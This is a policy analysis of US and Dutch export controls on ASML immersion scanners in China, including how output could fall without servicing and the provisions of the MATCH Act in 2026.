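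### How fast output could fall

Overlay could become a problem before the scanners stop working. The NXT:1980Di's matched-machine overlay of 2.5 nm already uses up the scanner's whole budget for a 7nm process. If a fab keeps each wafer on one machine, the error starts at 1.6 nm. Independent errors add as squares, so the room for further deterioration is:

√(2.5² − 1.6²) = 1.9 nm

A fab could therefore tolerate almost 2 nm more error by accepting longer queues. It isn't publicly known how many months without ASML's support would cause that much drift.

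The number of working scanners would fall more gradually, because fabs could dismantle some to repair others. If every scanner needs one part a year that only ASML can supply, and each dismantled scanner yields five such parts, the fabs would lose a fifth of their machines each year. The table applies this rate and three others, all illustrative, to the 270 NXT:1980i scanners in the CTS estimate.

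| Scanners lost each year | Left after three years | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 231 | 209 |
| 10% | 197 | 159 |
| 20% | 138 | 88 |
| 40% | 58 | 21 |

Even the last 21 scanners could process about 81,000 7nm wafers a month at the middle-case rate used for the capacity estimates. Huawei's AI and phone chips together need perhaps 27,500 a month in 2026, even if only half of the phone chips work. At the slowest rate, the 21 scanners could process 26,000 a month, slightly less than Huawei needs.

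If ASML stopped servicing the scanners and Chinese fabs reserved their best machines for AI chips, production of memory and older chips would suffer first. Lower yields could still hurt AI chip production sooner, because the dies are large and the overlay requirements are strict. AI chip production would also have little room to grow. To expand it, the fabs would need to move scanners between companies or buildings, and the careful setup each scanner needs after a move is harder without ASML.

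### What ASML may do in China now

No government has ordered a complete end to servicing. ASML may provide basic maintenance but not upgrades that would materially improve performance, according to Tom's Hardware's account of a Financial Times report. Several rules affect the work:

| Work | Current position |
|---|---|
| Routine maintenance by ASML | Allowed |
| Spare parts from the Netherlands for listed scanners | Covered by Dutch export licensing |
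| Upgrades that materially improve performance | Restricted |
| Work by Americans at advanced fabs | Restricted by the US since October 2022 |
| Work by independent engineers with second-hand parts | Largely outside ASML's control |

Graphien noted in 2024 that Dutch licences applied to physical goods, not technical services, so servicing itself had no expiry date. The distinction is less clear in practice because the Dutch order also covers software and technology for the listed scanners. An engineer's visit may also achieve little if the replacement part needs a licence.

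In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to let ASML's licences for spare parts expire at the end of that year. Graphien expected Chinese firms to stockpile key parts in the four months before then, and thought the restricted scanners would keep running well into 2025. ASML was still maintaining scanners in China in 2026, so the episode didn't really test how they would run without its servicing.

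Fabs have improved older NXT scanners without ASML. Tom's Hardware says that some of the parts used come from scanners dismantled outside China, and that the independent engineers who install them include former lithography specialists. Better stages and sensors can improve overlay by reducing vibration and thermal drift, even though the light and lens stay the same.

These upgrades show that fabs can replace some important modules themselves. But ASML was still allowed to maintain the same type of machine, so the upgrades don't show that a fab could do without ASML completely. They also make the current limit hard to enforce, because when a fab replaces a worn-out stage, the new one may be better than the original.

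### The case for ending service

A ban on new sales would leave the existing scanners in place. AEI argues that they could work indefinitely with continued maintenance and undermine every other restriction. It wants the US and its allies to end servicing for any scanner above a technical threshold, including those at fabs that aren't on a US list.

John Moolenaar, Brian Mast and other members of Congress have made a similar argument. In a letter reported by the electronics supplier IBS Electronics, they called controls on chipmaking equipment "one of America's most significant points of leverage" and asked for countrywide limits on the most critical machines, their components and their servicing.

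*Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, Lawfare, October 2026) also argues that servicing speeds up the development of Chinese scanners. This is plausible because SMIC tests Chinese machines in fabs full of working ASML ones. It can print most of a chip's layers on a trusted ASML scanner and only one on the Chinese machine, so if the chip fails, engineers know to check that layer first. Fabs without reliable ASML scanners would lose that advantage.

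Chiu also argues that the US could respond under its existing export rules. BIS already restricts American support for advanced fabs, and it could extend its foreign direct product rule to more of ASML's exports by removing the exemption for the Netherlands. AEI recommends negotiating with the Dutch government first. If that failed, the US could restrict the use of American components and software in servicing. AEI accepts that this would cause serious friction with the Netherlands and that China would probably retaliate.

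SMIC developed N+3 despite the limits the US has placed on American support since October 2022. Those limits are only a partial precedent, because a fab that loses support for its scanners has fewer alternatives. Chinese toolmakers already supply many etching and deposition machines, but no Chinese company has a proven replacement for an ASML immersion scanner.

### The case against

@lithos_graphein, who says he has worked in lithography for 30 years, argues that ending service would give Chinese toolmakers what they need most. His essay of November 2026 makes three connected claims:

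- **The machines.** About 350 scanners, which he values at more than $25 billion, would be free for Chinese firms to service and take apart. He compares this to flying 350 American B-21 bombers to China and leaving them there.
- **The data.** A Chinese toolmaker such as Aishengna could gain access to the machine data that ASML now keeps to itself, and learn from it how to improve a scanner.
- **The competition.** As long as fabs can buy and maintain ASML's scanners, they have little reason to accept a worse Chinese one.

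For the third claim, he cites Nikon, which still can't get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs even though he considers them as good as ASML's. He therefore sees no urgency. He argues that China will not develop advanced lithography quickly and that the chips it can make on today's machines will become obsolete.

ASML's managers give a similar warning. Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, told reporters in October that the proposed US ban would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive, thinks export controls should protect very advanced technology without leaving a country so hopeless that it doubles or triples its own efforts. *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, quotes him as saying that ASML has had nearly 100% of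 the Chinese market for almost 30 years.

In November Fouquet argued against a service ban in front of Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state. *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reports him saying that the scanners would keep running and other technicians would soon take over the repairs. He said ASML would no longer see how the machines were working, and Chinese fabs would gain maintenance skills that they would keep even if the policy changed. In an article published three days earlier, 快科技 reported that Fouquet compared the policy to cutting off food to people in a desert, who would then grow their own.

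Both articles refer to possible replacements for ASML's engineers, but some are doubtful. Canon does not make immersion scanners. Nikon does, but its engineers would need ASML's software and parts to restore an NXT machine to full performance, and Japan could impose its own restrictions.

ASML also has a financial interest in the outcome. According to i-SCOOP, ASML's 2025 sales from servicing and upgrades were €8.2 billion, a quarter of its total. In 2024 its revenue from China exceeded its sales of new systems there by about €1.3 billion, a rough measure of what it earned from servicing and upgrades in China. Fouquet could still be right about repairs, and few people know more about them than he does. @lithos_graphein writes under a pseudonym, so his interests can't be checked.

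### Where the arguments conflict

Supporters and opponents of a service ban agree that China's dependence on ASML is valuable to the US, but disagree about whether to use it now. A threat to end servicing can influence Chinese behaviour for as long as the servicing continues. Once ASML has left, the US can offer to restore servicing, but the offer becomes less attractive as Chinese fabs learn to manage without ASML.

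@lithos_graphein's competition argument has some support. Chinese fabs avoided domestic scanners until export controls tightened, and SMIC began testing one only in 2025. But his claim that exporting some immersion scanners would block Chinese competitors forever goes too far. Fear of a future ban was apparently enough to make SMIC start testing, even though Chinese firms bought 89 NXT:1980i scanners that year, by CTS's estimate, and ASML was still servicing the older ones.

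His data argument depends on the scanners continuing to run. In 2024 Graphien predicted that machines without spare parts would end up idle. Engineers can still study how an idle scanner is built, but it produces no new operating data. Chinese firms would therefore have to keep enough machines working and find a way to read their data before they could learn from it as ASML does. If they did both, some fabs would still be producing chips despite the end of service.

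Chiu's claim that servicing speeds up Chinese toolmakers and the competition argument can both be right. Working ASML scanners help a fab develop a Chinese machine, but they also make the fab less eager to buy one. After a cut-off, SMIC would have more reason to cooperate with Aishengna, but its equipment for doing so would be worse. Which effect is larger probably depends on how good the Chinese scanner is at the time. Reuters noted in July that successful deployment of Aishengna's machine would give fabs an alternative if governments restricted servicing.

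Whether ending servicing is worthwhile also depends on the time horizon. @lithos_graphein thinks that many people in Washington favour quick action because they expect artificial general intelligence soon. A temporary drop in Chinese chip output could justify losing influence later to someone who believes the next three years will be decisive, but not to someone more concerned about the 2030s.

### What taking scanners apart has yielded

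Chinese firms own their scanners and can already take them apart to study their construction. The main deterrent is that the owner would lose an expensive machine and probably ASML's help with it. Owners would have less to lose if ASML stopped servicing the scanners, but a toolmaker would need only a few to study, so access to 350 would not be proportionally more useful.

The known results are mixed. The unofficial upgrades of NXT scanners are the clearest success. Yuliangsheng's scanner may contain Zeiss lenses from dismantled machines, but reusing a lens is much easier than learning to make one. Wccftech's *Chinese Technicians Boldly Tried to Reverse Engineer ASML’s DUV Machines* (2025) relayed a report that technicians had broken a DUV scanner while taking it apart and then asked ASML for help. The report is thinly sourced, so it is weak evidence of Chinese engineers' abilities.

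The best-documented attempt to copy ASML's machines is the Shenzhen EUV prototype, which had made no chips by December 2025. Potkin's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* reported that former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering the company's machines. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) warns that China has often overstated such breakthroughs. The project had people with years of ASML experience as well as parts to study, so the parts alone can't explain its progress.

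*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) explains why a physical machine is of limited use. It was written after the US Commerce Department told ASML in June that it suspected an EUV scanner had reached China, which ASML denied. Engineers can learn about components and some design choices by examining a machine, but that doesn't give them the experience of making thousands of processes work together, ASML's supplier relationships or its maintenance skills.

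This weakens the claim that abandoned scanners would quickly lead to Chinese copies. But if ASML left, Chinese engineers would have to develop maintenance skills themselves. They would see which parts fail first, how a fault in one module affects another, and which corrections restore overlay. They would learn much more from a few hundred working machines than from one in a laboratory. @lithos_graphein's argument is therefore stronger as a case that China would gain repair experience and data than as a case that it would copy the scanners.

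### What evidence would separate the predictions

Spare parts are the largest unknown. No public inventory shows how many laser chambers, immersion hoods or sensors Chinese fabs have stored. CXMT and YMTC reportedly bought machines meant to cover three years of expansion, and could strip some for parts if they were willing to give up new machines. A reader of Graphien's article cited a 2024 press report that Russia was still getting parts for its old ASML machines, apparently mostly through China. That suggests some parts get around the restrictions, though small parts for old scanners are easier to obtain than modules for hundreds of NXT machines.

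If ASML did withdraw, the first two years would provide much better evidence:

| What to watch | If servicing gives the US leverage | If withdrawal mainly helps China |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's 7nm output | Falls, or stops growing | Dips and then recovers |
| Overlay in new chips | Gets worse | Stays about the same |
| Parts for ASML scanners | Fabs strip machines to get them | Chinese firms make good replacements |
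| Chinese scanners | Stay in testing | Enter regular production sooner |

Outsiders could observe some of this without help from the fabs. Teardown analysts already measure the width and spacing of the wires in SMIC's chips, so they could also look for worse alignment between layers. SMIC sells only chips that pass its tests, so examining a single phone chip wouldn't be enough. If supplies of a chip fell while its layers stayed well aligned, SMIC might be discarding more of its output.

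@lithos_graphein's prediction requires Chinese toolmakers to use what they learn from the repair work and machine data to build scanners with tighter overlay, which could take longer than two years to show. A recovery in output alone wouldn't prove him right, because independent engineers might keep the ASML scanners running without teaching Aishengna how to build a better one.

Before any government decides on a cut-off, ASML could reduce the uncertainty by sharing its data on how often its engineers replace each part, how long scanners run between visits and how quickly overlay drifts when a visit is late. Even averages for the NXT:1980i would replace guesswork in estimates of how many scanners would still be making 7nm chips a year after servicing stopped.

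## The proposed US ban on sales and servicing, April to December 2026

The MATCH Act would stop ASML from selling immersion scanners to China and give the US control over servicing the ones already there, whether or not the Dutch government agreed. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defense bill, but it was not yet law.

### What the bill covers

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, and ten co-sponsors from both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April. Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim led the companion bill of 13 April, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

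Both bills would ban certain machines from all of China, including every immersion scanner. The House bill adds "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". This would replace the Dutch thresholds of 1.50 and 2.40 nm and close the gap that lets ASML sell the NXT:1965Ci without a licence. The ban also covers components, including spare parts, and tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in HBM. HBM limits Huawei's output more than scanner time does, so restricting these tools could affect AI chips sooner than restricting scanners.

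A much wider ban would apply to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, along with their subsidiaries and affiliates, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Rep. Baumgartner. These companies would lose access to almost all equipment with a link to American technology, including dry scanners. The House bill also covers fabs that manufacture at the direction of one of these companies, so Huawei could not avoid the ban by ordering chips from a newly founded partner, as it could under the Entity List.

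The same ban would cover every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, so the bill is also meant to cut off the supply of Japanese parts for Chinese immersion scanners.

Existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, are exempt. The exemption would not cover a new plant, even one built by Samsung.

### What happens if allies don't follow

The US government would have to start negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan as soon as the bill became law. Both original versions of the bill give the government 150 days to persuade them to adopt matching controls. It could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps".

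The bills differ on what happens next. Under the House bill, US controls follow automatically unless officials certify that all the supplier countries have complied. The Senate bill deals with each country separately. Before the US can control exports from the Netherlands, officials must certify that they have exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would materially harm national security. An administration that didn't want a confrontation could argue that talks were still under way, although the Senate bill allows only one extension.

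The Office of Sen. Kim describes the deadline as applying to allies that "cannot demonstrate progress". The text is stricter. An ally that shows progress gets only the extension, and it must put its own controls into effect to avoid US controls altogether.

The US can lift its controls once an ally has adopted equivalent ones, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own. The House bill expires five years after it becomes law, while the Senate bill has no expiry date. If the House bill became law at the end of 2026, it would lapse at the end of 2031, just before the earliest date in the AI Futures Project's base-rate range for 7nm-capable Chinese scanners.

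### How the servicing ban became a licence requirement

The House text softened within three weeks. Baumgartner offered a replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for the Foreign Affairs Committee's meeting on 22 April. In June he filed a similar text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the defense bill. The last row of the table comes from Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which describes the negotiations and draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting.

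| Version | Time for allies to align | Possible extension | Servicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April | 150 days | 90 days | Licence required, applications refused |
| Senate bill, 13 April | 150 days | 90 days | Licence required, applications refused |
| House substitute, April | 240 days | 60 days | Licence required |
| House defense bill amendment, June | 240 days | 60 days | Licence required |
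| Compromise, December | 150 days | – | Licence required |

The original bills define servicing broadly, to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training, remote diagnosis and advice on adjusting a process. Under both bills, the US would refuse all of this for immersion scanners anywhere in China, except those in the exempt foreign-owned fabs.

The later House texts keep the definition but no longer order officials to refuse the applications. They set a "presumption of denial" for exports, which means refusal unless the applicant can justify an exception, and only require a licence for servicing. One clause makes the servicing rule unclear, because under it officials would certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". That could mean the same standard as for exports, which would extend the presumption of denial to servicing, or the same standard in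 the US and allied countries.

The effect would therefore depend more on how BIS decided applications than on the licence requirement itself. BIS could refuse every application from ASML, or it could allow routine repairs at memory fabs and refuse them at SMIC's 7nm lines. After 2020 it approved a high share of applications to sell to SMIC, which shows that a licence requirement can fall far short of a ban.

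The later House texts also drop Huawei and Hua Hong from the companies they name, so those companies' fabs would be covered only if they made advanced chips. Hua Hong is preparing to make such chips with the 7nm-class processes it is licensing from SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported that the texts also remove the blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which memory makers use to cut deep, narrow holes. Immersion scanners stay on the list, but the texts now refer to a category in the US export regulations instead of naming them. The texts leave out one of that category's criteria, apparently the overlay limit, so the result for scanners should be the same.

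### From a separate bill to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The bill did not get its own floor vote in the following months. Supporters instead tried to attach it and two measures on AI chips to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, as Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

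The House passed its defense bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version was stalled, according to MeriTalk. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), a mid-October comparison of the two chambers' texts, still had to use a committee draft for the Senate. Leaders of both chambers later agreed to include the three export measures in the final package.

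On 3 December, Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed. He chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which has authority over export controls. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that this was the first time he had signalled support. Faisal reported the next day that Congress could publish the package within days.

Attaching the MATCH Act to the defense bill greatly improves the act's chances, because members who object to it would have to vote against the whole package. The text could still be removed. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got another chip export measure taken out of that year's defense bill.

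### How US law would reach a Dutch scanner

The US would use the foreign direct product rule and related provisions to require an American licence on top of the Dutch one:

1. **Find a link to American technology.** Under the MATCH Act, any one of three links is enough. The scanner may contain controlled American parts, however small their share of its value. It, or the plant or a major component that produced it, may be the direct product of American software or technology. Or it may contain a chip that someone presumably designed or made with American technology.
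2. **Define the destination.** For an immersion scanner, this is any place in China apart from the exempt fabs. For other equipment, it is a fab that the bill covers.
3. **Remove the Dutch exemption.** BIS exempted the Netherlands from its rule of December 2024, which already uses the link through chips. The later House texts specifically mention removing such exemptions.
4. **Require a US licence.** ASML would have to apply to BIS even if it already had a Dutch licence for the same machine, and BIS would normally refuse.
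5. **Penalise violations.** US law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, which for a €65 million scanner is €130 million. BIS can also cut a company off from American goods.

ASML couldn't easily avoid the ban by redesigning its scanners. It could replace Cymer's American light sources with Gigaphoton's, but a scanner contains many chips, and the bill presumes that each has an American link unless ASML shows otherwise.

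The bills would also let the US act less directly, by restricting what buyers may do with American components. BIS could bar Cymer from supplying a light source for any scanner bound for China. The Dutch government would still formally control the export, but ASML would need another light source for those scanners.

Export controls are harder to apply to servicing than to sales, because a Dutch engineer who recalibrates a scanner in Shanghai might not export anything. The bills therefore attach the licence requirement to the machine, so anyone who services a scanner with an American link would need a licence. The House texts also suggest clarifying an existing US rule that forbids people to use, sell or service an item when they know it is connected to an export violation. It is uncertain how that rule would apply to scanners that ASML sold legally years ago.

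### How the CTS proposals differ

CTS proposes narrower restrictions. The US and its allies would end all exports of immersion scanners to China and restrict parts and servicing for fabs that make advanced chips. If the allies refused, the US would use the foreign direct product rule.

CTS agrees with the MATCH Act on exports, but the original bills go further on servicing because they would also end servicing for scanners at ordinary 28nm fabs. The CTS version would do less harm to production of older chips, but it requires someone to establish what each fab makes. A company could also move a scanner to a 28nm line to get it repaired, then later use it or its parts to make 7nm chips. CTS wants to prevent such conversions, so its proposal depends on inspections or on ASML knowing where its machines are.

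The US government could carry out most of the CTS plan without Congress by withdrawing the Dutch exemption. The MATCH Act would mainly add a deadline, so the decision to act would not be entirely the administration's.

### Positions in Washington, Europe and Beijing

The Trump administration's record on chip exports is mixed. The White House backed Nvidia's campaign against the 2025 measure, and the administration still considers sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. But on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. None of these actions concerned scanners, so they are weak evidence of the administration's view of the MATCH Act. It could also favour tight controls but dislike a law that sets its timetable for negotiating with allies. The compromise on servicing leaves it considerable freedom whether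 or not it supports the act.

The Dutch government openly opposes the bill. Rob Jetten, the prime minister, called it "extremely unwise" at the start of December, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. People's Daily is Chinese state media and has an obvious reason to publicise the dispute, but members of the Dutch parliament also urged the government to resist the bill, and some called for European measures to protect companies such as ASML, according to 快科技.

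These objections are mainly about who sets the controls, and they don't rule out a stricter Dutch policy. The Dutch government could refuse all further licences for the NXT:1980i under existing law while still rejecting the American claim to jurisdiction. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, made a similar distinction on 30 November when he said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

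Japan has different interests. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon, Canon and ASML among the bill's main targets, but Nikon sells few immersion scanners and Canon makes none. Tokyo Electron, which sells coating, etching and deposition machines to many Chinese fabs, has more to lose. According to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, Japan has controlled 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, so it has a licensing system it could tighten. If only the Netherlands adopted the American rules, Japanese companies could keep supplying parts for Chinese scanners until US controls applied to them.

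ASML opposes the bill and calls it a bad idea that would speed up Chinese competition.

China's government denounced the move to add the measures to the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains. It also has a legal basis for retaliation in regulations that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued on 7 April. These allow countermeasures against foreign laws that unlawfully apply beyond their own countries' borders and harm Chinese interests. The regulations are unlikely to be a response to Baumgartner's bill, which he introduced five days earlier, because regulations like these usually take much longer than that to draft.

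The regulations create a risk for ASML that American law can't remove, because refusing to service SMIC's scanners on US orders might count as a harmful act in China. They don't specify what China would do to the company. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, says ASML risks being squeezed from both sides.

### Whether stopping sales would slow China's chip production

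A ban cannot take back the scanners China already has, so its supporters focus on limiting growth. Imports at the 2025 rate would give China 82% more scanner time over five years. Opponents can reply that Huawei's present output needs only a handful of scanners, so a ban would have little effect on AI chips for several years. That is true for 2027, but a scanner lasts well over a decade. If scanner time became scarce in the early 2030s, a ban imposed then would be too late to stop China from buying the machines it was already using.

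CNAS (2025) cites the ban on selling EUV scanners to China as a precedent and considers it remarkably successful, because China has since spent years on expensive attempts to develop its own. The comparison makes an immersion ban look more promising than it is. China had no EUV scanners in commercial production when the Netherlands stopped sales, but it has already acquired hundreds of immersion scanners.

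Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, goes too far in claiming that without these tools "China can't make their own chips", because it can make them on the tools it already owns. His claim would be closer to the truth if servicing ended as well and the scanners wore out. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, says that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. It based that on the April text, which required officials to refuse servicing. The December compromise wouldn't necessarily have the same result.

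### ASML's revenue and the alliance

IO+ estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, close to all of the company's expected business in China in 2026. The loss would probably be smaller, because ASML could still sell to exempt foreign-owned fabs and sell dry scanners to Chinese companies that the bill doesn't cover. But the bill would bar nearly all business with SMIC and the big memory makers, which are among ASML's largest Chinese customers.

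ASML says it needs its revenue to pay for research, an argument any company could make. The argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because demand elsewhere has grown and China's share of ASML's sales has fallen. Other chipmakers might also buy some of the immersion scanners that Chinese fabs no longer could, though not necessarily at once or at the same price.

American toolmakers also complain that current rules favor their foreign competitors. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the US forbids Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research to service equipment in China's advanced fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may still do so. The House texts from April and June were written partly to address this, and they bar officials from using the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. To a Dutch reader, this makes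 a national security measure look more like trade policy.

The risk to the alliance is harder to quantify. The US depends on the Dutch government to license ASML's exports, on Dutch customs to check them, and on both for information about who is buying, and it would need that help to enforce any ban. Supporters answer that years of negotiation left Chinese firms free to buy 70% of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024, and that the bill's restrictions would stop applying as soon as an ally adopts its own controls. The Senate version describes a diplomatic agreement as "the best and most sustainable path" and directs officials to consider positive incentives, though neither bill provides money for them.

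The Dutch introduced their earlier controls after American pressure, so a deadline might work too. It might also make agreement harder, because if the Dutch government tightened its rules in 2027, it would look as if it had obeyed a foreign law that its prime minister had condemned.

### Chinese toolmakers and older chips

ASML's warning about Chinese competition is most convincing for older chips. A ban on all immersion scanners would leave Chinese companies that want to expand 28nm lines without a foreign supplier. That would give Aishengna or SMEE customers for the machines they are closest to being able to make, and the revenue and experience would help them improve.

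Supporters reply that Chinese toolmakers already have a protected market because of the government's quota for domestic equipment, and that the MATCH Act would restrict the toolmakers' imported parts at the same time as it gave them customers. With about 20 scanners planned for 2027, Aishengna couldn't replace ASML's sales soon even if every machine worked. But restricting parts would work only if Japan cooperated and governments could control the second-hand trade.

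The bill could also reduce the supply of older chips for cars and appliances. Baumgartner's office says the ban covers equipment for "advanced and legacy chips". Ending new sales would leave existing lines running but reduce new capacity in China, so buyers would depend more on fabs in Taiwan, Europe, the US and elsewhere. Some supporters would count that as a benefit. Ending servicing would be more disruptive, because output from lines that carmakers already rely on could fall before anyone had built replacements.

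An exemption for older fabs would protect that supply, but their owners could then move the scanners to 7nm lines, which is what a countrywide ban is meant to prevent.

### Buying before the deadline

The time allowed for negotiations is also time for Chinese firms to buy. At the 2025 rate of 89 scanners a year, the number they could receive is:

150 days: 89 × 150 / 365 = 37 scanners

240 days: 89 × 240 / 365 = 59 scanners

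It would be 73 with a 300-day extension, the longest in the House's later texts. The bills require officials who extend the deadline to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. Chinese purchases appear to have slowed in 2026, so the real numbers might be lower. But the prospect of a ban gives buyers a reason to speed up again, as they did before the Dutch order of September 2023.

This time the Dutch government has more control over the outcome. Every NXT:1980i now needs a Dutch licence, so the government could hold back deliveries during the talks. It could not do the same with the NXT:1965Ci unless it changed its order again.
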